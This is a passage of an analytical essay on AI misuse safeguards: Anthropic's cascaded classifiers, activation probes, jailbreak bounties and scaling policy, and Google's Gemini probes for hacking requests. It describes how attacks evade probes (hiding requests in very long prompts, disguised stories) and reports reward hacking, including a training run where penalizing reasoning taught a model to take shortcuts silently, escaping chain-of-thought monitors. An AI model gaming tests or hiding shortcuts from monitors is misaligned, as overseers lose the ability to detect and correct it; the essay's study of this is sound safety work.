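To bring the cost back down, the researchers turned to a cascade, with a cheap classifier as the first stage and an expensive one as the second. Its cost is

> total cost = first-stage cost + (share escalated × second-stage cost)

In Anthropic's first attempt at a cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The new system needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier by itself and had almost the same vulnerability rate. Switching to a newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three even without the cascade, so the cascade accounts for only part of the reduction.

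In a cascade, the second stage examines only what the first stage sends it, so an attack that fools the first stage gets no further scrutiny, whereas in ordinary defense in depth either layer can block an answer and an attack has to beat both. The first stage of a cascade therefore has to be oversensitive. This is workable because a false alarm there uses some computing but the user never notices it.

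This version was not unbreakable. Experts working outside Anthropic's bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Reading the model's activations

Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, so the researchers replaced that classifier with an activation probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of Claude's activations at each token and converts it into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

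Each conversation used to train the probe has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without penalty, while a confident false alarm would incur a heavy penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. Without these two changes, the probe missed considerably more attacks.

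On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the finished probe did almost as well as the external classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, at lower cost. This fits Yang's finding on agent safeguards, where adding a set of simple rules to one AI judge helped more than adding a second judge.

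In the final system, the decision on an escalated exchange depends on both the probe and an external classifier:

> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier. If running that classifier on every exchange would add 24% to the cost of running Claude, about the overhead of the revised 2025 system, then running it only on escalated exchanges adds 0.055 × 24%, or about 1.3%. The probe itself costs almost nothing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the model would cost less to run while the classifier would cost the same. It would also rise if more of the traffic looked suspicious, reaching 4.8% at a 20% escalation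 rate.

For the hypothetical lab that spends $100 million a year on computing, reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1.3% would lower the safeguard's yearly cost from $23.7 million to $1.3 million. If the harm would cause a $2 billion loss, the classifiers would break even by cutting its yearly probability by about 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 points at the old cost. This calculation leaves out false positives and retrofits.

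### How much better the redesign is

Cunningham and colleagues give the following results for each stage of the redesign. The computing figures are percentages of the extra computing the older system added to running Claude, so the final 3.5 means 3.5% of that amount.

| System | Relative compute overhead (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
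|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The saving in computing is large enough that no reasonable quibble about measurement would remove it. The other two columns need more caution.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no method that got usable answers to all eight questions. One discovery is too few to show that this system is the most robust of the four. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for judging both sides of the exchange together is stronger. Testers found eight vulnerabilities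 in about 993,000 queries to the three systems that do so, less than half the older system's rate. Anthropic also changed the tests. It replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, and it raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have encouraged people to try harder.

Anthropic's summary describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That drop is measured from the 0.38% reported in early 2025, which isn't comparable. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons, and it could have been due to chance. The 0.05% is the share of live traffic that a system with broader rules refused. Cunningham and colleagues' table puts the older design at 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system also refuses somewhat more than the two versions before it,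 so the last large reduction in computing may have caused a few extra refusals.

Both figures presumably include some refusals of harmful requests, so neither is strictly a false-positive rate. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, which most users of a general chatbot would never notice.

### Fable 5 and the return of broad blocking

Within months, Anthropic was again blocking a lot of harmless work. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker Claude model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that, according to Anthropic, this left over 95% of sessions unaffected. That figure covers the classifiers for hacking and for attempts to copy the model, as well as those for biology and chemistry.

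The classifiers affected biologists much more than that average suggests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests indicated that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic knew that the classifier was too broad, but waiting for a better one would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

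Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that biology requests were going to the weaker model about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. The announcement doesn't give the compute overhead, so it is unclear whether the 1% figure holds for Fable 5.

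The remaining drawback is harder to remove. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. As with exploit code, the same work can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A more accurate classifier is little help if a vaccine researcher and an attacker would send the same request.

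Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor, describes Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for people and organizations that the company has vetted. Life scientists can apply for access through a verification program. This allows useful work that the classifier would otherwise block, but it adds the expense of vetting and makes safety depend partly on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

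The safeguards also hindered outside scrutiny. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

The redesign seems to have nearly eliminated the trade-off between robustness and computing. The trade-off between robustness and useful work remains, but its causes have changed. In early 2025, much of it came from classifier mistakes, which better rules and training could reduce. By late 2026, more of it came from questions whose answers are valuable to one person and dangerous in the hands of another, and these become more common as models grow more capable. Anthropic applies the restrictions only where it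 thinks a model's abilities call for them. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic doesn't redirect biology questions from Claude Opus 5 to a weaker model, as it does with Fable 5, because it considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field.

### What the classifiers leave unprotected

In September 2026, the American radio station WDBO carried a report that Anthropic had caught unnamed people seeking its models' help with work that might have led to a biological weapon. In its system card, Anthropic judges that its protections make the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible".

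Thousands of hours of human testing may be weaker evidence about this risk than they appear. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported building an automated system to attack its own biological weapons classifiers. The company compared it with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of deployed classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic hasn't yet published the details, and it didn't say in the update whether any of the attacks was universal. If outsiders can build something similar, a safeguard that withstands 1,700 hours of human effort might not withstand automated attacks for long. Anthropic can use the same tool to find weaknesses first, but it has to keep doing so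 for as long as the model is available.

A classifier trained on rules about weapons does not guard against fraud. It also offers no protection if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, so Anthropic lists security against theft as a separate safeguard. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and left open how well the method would work in other settings.

Mistakes in connecting the classifiers to the model can matter as much as their accuracy. During the prototype test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a much larger gap, which Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report. From May 2025 to April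 2026, while Anthropic was developing and testing the lower-compute system, 133 million conversations with contractors ran without the biological weapons classifiers. A computing overhead of about 1% would have been a poor reason to leave them out.

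## Anthropic's decision to apply stronger protection before the risk was proven

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a standard meant for models that could give novices significant help with weapons of mass destruction. The company did not know whether Opus 4 could give that help, but applied the standard because it could not rule it out. The standard included classifiers against weapons misuse, other, slower checks, rewards for outsiders who found weaknesses, and tighter security around the model.

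### Protection by default

The decision follows from how Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023, that pairs capability thresholds with standards of protection. Earlier models all ran under the Level 2 standard, which includes refusal training and defenses against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls for Level 3 when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline is what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

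Under the policy, Anthropic has to make the case that a model is far enough below this threshold. If it can't, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold. An inconclusive test therefore leads to more protection, whereas a lean design would add none until someone had shown it was needed.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company decided, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to put its next most advanced model under Level 3 without waiting for proof that the model needed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed at Level 2 but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected them to need a lot of refining. The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively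 different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, improved less and stayed at Level 2.

The decision was only partly voluntary. Anthropic chose to prepare early, but once it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, its policy required Level 3 protections. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove the protections if the model turned out not to need them.

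### A narrow target

Level 3 covers deployment and security. Anthropic's deployment safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability, and the company must be highly protected against most attempts to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. For the deployment case, the policy requires Anthropic to map the likely threats, use several layers of safeguards, have people test the system by attacking it, fix weaknesses quickly, monitor use, set conditions for trusted users, and cover copies of the model that run on other companies' platforms.

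None of this settles how robust the safeguards need to be. In its safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't ground the risk in real-world statistics. It settled for a qualitative test of whether it had identified the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It considered stricter readings, such as having to block every route however unlikely, and rejected them partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits. So even here Anthropic set the limit by weighing costs against benefits, and it did this for its own standard without quantifying either.

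The company calls the deployment measures narrowly focused because they target extended help with making a weapon. After consulting biosecurity experts, it concluded that a novice would probably need weeks or months, and dozens of answers, to make one. The safeguards therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which could supply all of those answers. They are not meant to stop someone from learning a single widely available fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, or to address harms unrelated to these weapons. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

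Narrowness may also make the classifiers more secure. Anthropic argues that a small target gives people less reason to look for a jailbreak.

The weak point is the assumption that a novice would need sustained help from AI. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a good plan in a short session and then carry it out over several months without AI. The classifiers should still make this harder, but Anthropic says it is less confident in their protection against it.

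### Many layers against one harm

Within this narrow scope, Anthropic layers its protections. Refusal training and real-time classifiers both try to stop a harmful answer before the user can read it. Anthropic tested the release version of the classifiers on attacks that had worked against an early version. The release version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. Because the test used old attacks, it is only weak evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

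Offline classifiers carry out the slower second round of review, which uses more computing power and is more accurate. Their main use is to measure how often the real-time classifiers fail and how often they block harmless requests.

An attack that gets past one classifier may well get past a larger one of the same kind, so it helps that other layers of protection rely on people. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. It estimated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to find one could earn $520 an hour by reporting it. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

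When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to generate many variations and trains a new classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 attack prompts, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could add days. The new classifier also blocked more legitimate science, with false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this increase by adding harmless examples to the training data.

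With all of this in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 36 to 73 days a year. That would seriously hinder a novice who needs steady guidance over several months, because they would keep losing access. The estimate is reassuring only if novices do need such sustained help, since someone who can save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak is available would be hindered much less.

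### Securing the weights

A single theft of the weights would defeat all the safeguards Anthropic places around the model, because the thief could run the model without them. The company introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent such a theft.

Most of these measures are standard in other security-conscious organizations. An employee who wants access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers block software that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic had also put 5.2% of its staff on security and related work, just inside the 5–10% it had expected in its policy.

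A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the files are so large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about 116 days, which leaves far more time to notice it. Anthropic described its first version of this control as preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

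### Blocked work and exemptions

Some legitimate customers need the answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic lets organizations apply for exemptions and checks that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its usage rules. An approved customer is exempt from certain classifier actions, but Anthropic still monitors the account and can switch the classifiers back on.

An attacker could pose as a legitimate laboratory or steal an approved customer's access key, so Anthropic's contractors look especially for leaked keys from exempt organizations. Exemptions also do little for a student or an independent biologist with no organization to vet.

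In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's later rewriting of the policy, gives a personal account of running the safeguards. The regular work included handling customers' complaints about false positives and ruling on their requests for exemptions, though he doesn't give numbers. Security researchers had much less to complain about in the 2025 classifiers, because these didn't cover hacking. The policy then listed cyberattacks only as an ability to investigate, with no fixed threshold. Customers and security researchers both had more reason to object a year later to Fable 5's much broader blocking, which Anthropic has since narrowed for biology.

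### The change to the insider rule

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard. The old text had not required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still had to protect the weights against other employees, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

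Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. The danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft of the model's weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view these employees hardly affect the risk. Level 3 security also applies to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, the company was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself than about theft.

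Outside critics objected that Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it, and suspected that its security had not met the old wording. They also noted that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, since the policy doesn't explain what counts as a system that processes weights. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against criminals either.

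The last objection is somewhat convincing, although one stolen account shouldn't be enough because the rules require a second person's approval. Anthropic's argument from small numbers is less convincing, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic lists this possibility in its own safeguards report but considers it unlikely.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic met the old wording. According to Karnofsky, staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required security that could stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. This disagreement suggests that the old wording was too unclear to serve as a firm commitment, though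 it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its policy.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), keeps the protections already in use and loosens the commitments about future ones.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against help with known kinds of weapons | Level 3 required if Anthropic can't rule out the threshold | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them whatever competitors do |
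| Safeguards not ready in time | Restrict release and further training | General commitment dropped; delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against state-level thieves | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the industry as a whole |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

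Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models.

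The old commitments were also conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, point out that an escape clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They say the company used to start with strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds more if others do the same or if it is well ahead.

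Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances. Some of the higher requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND's finding that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable states.

Karnofsky adds a less flattering reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but doesn't think the company gave in to it. Such pressure is a serious problem for any rule that demands protection whenever a company can't rule out a danger, because the company has more reason to conclude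 that it can rule the danger out as the protection gets more expensive.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the rewrite to politics. Anthropic announced the rewrite on the same day that news broke that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing the company to give the military unrestrained access to Claude. Despite the timing, the dispute is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year.

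Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favorably. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new risk reports. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades itself, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering the same transparency.

### How Anthropic has classified later models

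Version 3 divides the weapons threshold in two. The lower threshold concerns novices getting help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The higher one concerns more capable groups getting help with new kinds that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear. Above the higher threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as Level 3, applied to a wider range of uses.

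According to its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

According to its revision log, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July, both times to match the danger more closely. A model that falls below a threshold today might have reached last year's version.

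Anthropic has also acted before a risk was proven in areas other than biology. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the full job of a junior AI researcher, but said that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was an easy case for caution, because a report costs far less than a new set of safeguards.

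### Whether acting early paid off

Waiting for better information would not have quickly settled how risky Opus 4 was. More than nine months after the release, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and could no longer argue convincingly that it was low. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that insisted on proof would have run several generations of models without the safeguards.

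This doesn't show that the safeguards prevented anything. If the risk was very low all along, the safeguards used computing and staff time and blocked work, and Anthropic gained only experience.

That experience seems to have been valuable. Anthropic concluded it could run Level 3 at a reasonable cost, and its researchers found ways to run the classifiers with far less computing. Karnofsky believes the company's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. Much of the difficulty was organizational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into working products and keep them there as the products changed, and cloud companies that offered Claude had to run the same checks. This can easily go wrong, as it did when 133 million contractor conversations ran without the biological weapons classifiers. It is better to discover such a gap while it is still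 unclear whether the model is dangerous.

Writing the safeguards report also helped, because the company had to gather its evidence in one place and find the weakest points. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later proposed changes to the classifiers or exemptions, colleagues often objected that the company would have to explain the changes in the next update.

Acting early also meant doing less of other work. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics deserved so much of the company's effort, and suspects that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Karnofsky worked on the policy and has reason to think well of it, which gives these doubts some credibility.

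The original argument depended partly on Level 3 being reversible, and that part has weakened. In May 2025 Anthropic could say that it might return to Level 2 if further tests were reassuring. Those tests were inconclusive, and in version 3 the company promised to keep the protections or improve on them. A safeguard adopted early as a precaution can easily become permanent in this way, so a lab should budget for running it indefinitely.

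Applying stronger protection before the risk was proven was manageable for Anthropic at Level 3. At the next level, the same rule might have stopped the company from training new models, and Anthropic changed the rule before reaching that level.

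## Google's cheap probes and its protection of readable reasoning

Google has published detailed error rates for activation probes that detect people seeking Gemini's help with cyberattacks. The probes need very little computing and do nearly as well as a full language model, though both miss many disguised attacks. Google has also published evidence about monitoring the reasoning steps that current models write out before they answer. This monitoring also needs little computing, but a small mistake in training can weaken it.

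### A probe for hacking requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. Each probe reads the model's activations for each token at one layer near the middle. The simplest version scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. If the average exceeds a cut-off, the system can intervene before Gemini answers.

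The probe costs very little to run, but using a separate language model as capable as Gemini to check every prompt could double the cost of running the service.

Hacking requests can resemble legitimate security work and even ordinary programming, so the researchers also tested the probes on harmless prompts of both kinds, such as a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

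### Why long prompts defeated the early probes

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. When the researchers hid harmful requests in such long prompts, the averaging probe missed 99% of them because the surrounding text diluted their effect on the average. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average.

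An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. Even if each harmless token gets very little weight, hundreds of thousands of them can outweigh a short request.

The researchers next tried a design they call MultiMax, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. This eliminated dilution, and one version missed just 0.4% of the long attacks. But that version also flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts, because a prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to produce a stray high score. Some other versions did far worse.

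The design they selected for further tests computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. This makes one odd token less likely to raise an alarm, while a short harmful passage still gets a high score. Anthropic similarly averaged its probe's scores over 16 tokens.

Google trained the redesigned probes only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations don't fit in the memory of the training chips. The table compares the main designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier.

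| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
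| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error in the last column depends on a judgment about which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most users have nothing to do with hacking. They count a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of those questions and Flash flagged 14%, so either classifier would interrupt security professionals far more often than other users.

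### Combining a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues write in one caption that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cost advantage is clear, but in their full results Flash has a lower weighted error than every probe. The error bars are wide, so the best probes seem about as good as Flash on this measure.

The selected probe and Flash are good at different things. The probe missed fewer of the long attacks, and it missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. Flash did much better on attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories, and on conversations that turned malicious after several harmless turns, of which it missed 14% and the probe missed 26%. Differences like these make a second layer worth having, as Yang found with pattern-matching rules and AI judges.

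The researchers combined the two in a cascade. The probe alone classifies prompts that it scores very low or very high, and Flash classifies the uncertain ones. At the best setting, Flash classifies about 8% of prompts, and the error is lower than for either classifier alone. A cheaper setting can still beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. If running Flash on every prompt doubled the cost of running a model, this cascade would add about 2%, close to the 1.3% calculated for Anthropic's classifiers. The error bars overlap here too, so the saving in computing is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

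The probe in this cascade can flag a prompt without Flash reviewing it, so Flash cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms. Anthropic's cascade does not have this weakness.

Kramár and colleagues say none of their methods significantly reduces the success of attacks adapted to the defense, and they doubt that anyone can easily fix this. They tested the methods only on prompts, whereas Anthropic's newer classifiers judge the prompt and answer together. The work informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini products, but the figures are for research versions and may not match what users experience.

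### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The probe project also produced a small example of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to search for new jailbreaks. Some of its jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the server, and the missing responses were scored as successes. The researchers fixed this by scoring missing responses as failures.

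Large models take similar shortcuts in training. For example, a model asked to fix a program may change the test that checks the fix. An obvious remedy is to penalize each shortcut the grading system detects.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

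These percentages measure different things, so counts are easier to compare. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 were silent. If the signs in its solutions track the true number of shortcuts, those 100 became 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore seems to reflect how often the model used certain words, and it greatly overstates any improvement in the model's behavior.

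Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty, and not training alone, made the model stop mentioning them.

### How a penalty teaches silence

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward, and a model can avoid this penalty by either giving up shortcuts or no longer mentioning them. An invented example shows when no longer mentioning them earns more reward.

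Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point when the grader spots a shortcut. An honest attempt passes half the time, so it earns 0.5 points on average. A shortcut always passes. If the model describes the shortcut in reasoning the grader can read, the grader spots it 90% of the time, and the shortcut earns 0.1 points on average. If the model doesn't mention the shortcut, the grader has to judge from the program alone and spots it 30% of the time. The shortcut then earns 0.7 points on average, more than an honest attempt.

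Over many rounds, training makes the silent shortcut more common. This doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, because runs that happen not to mention the shortcut get more reward. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, they would get the most reward and the penalty would work as intended, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model finds hard.

The damage appears later, when the lab relies on the reasoning to monitor the model. Based on the figures from Google's run, a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would go from missing 11.2% of shortcuts to missing 36.4%, even though the monitor itself hadn't changed. The lab has two safeguards, training against shortcuts and monitoring for them, but the shortcuts that survive training are increasingly the ones monitoring can't catch, which makes this a common-cause failure. The lab could also misjudge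 whether the training worked, because anyone who measured success by reading the reasoning would see a misleadingly large improvement.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

A monitor that examines the finished program or the model's actions should be less affected, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. Activation probes might also help, but the Gemini paper doesn't provide evidence of this, because its probes were built to detect harmful requests from users, not misbehavior by the model. A lab that used a probe's score as a training penalty would probably also risk teaching the model to evade the probe.

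### The price of leaving reasoning alone

Google's choice not to grade a model's reasoning takes no extra computing, but the grader will miss some shortcuts it could have caught. When a model openly writes that it will alter a test, the reasoning is the easiest place to catch it. A grader that ignores the reasoning has to detect the shortcut from the result.

In the invented example, open and silent shortcuts both earn 0.7 points when the grader can't see the reasoning. The model gains nothing by hiding them, but they still earn more than honest work. To make honest work score higher, the lab would have to catch more than half of the shortcuts from the program alone. That requires better tests and graders, which are slower and more expensive to build than a penalty on text the lab already has. Dragan and Popa acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon tried in rare cases to game its grading during training,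 though it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior.

The restraint still looks worthwhile on Google's figures. If a monitor misses 36.4% of shortcuts instead of 11.2%, the penalty has to eliminate about 69% of all shortcuts to keep the number of undetected ones the same. The penalty in Google's run fell far short of that. However, the 26% rise doesn't prove that the penalty made shortcuts more common, because models often find more of them as training continues. Talk of shortcuts stayed constant in the comparison run, but that doesn't settle the question either, since it measures what the model wrote and not how many shortcuts it took.

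These results come from one small run and one comparison. A larger model might respond differently, and a more carefully designed penalty might do less damage. The measurements are also indirect, because researchers have to identify silent shortcuts from the solutions. The direction of the effect seems believable because the mechanism is simple and the comparison supports it, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to other models.

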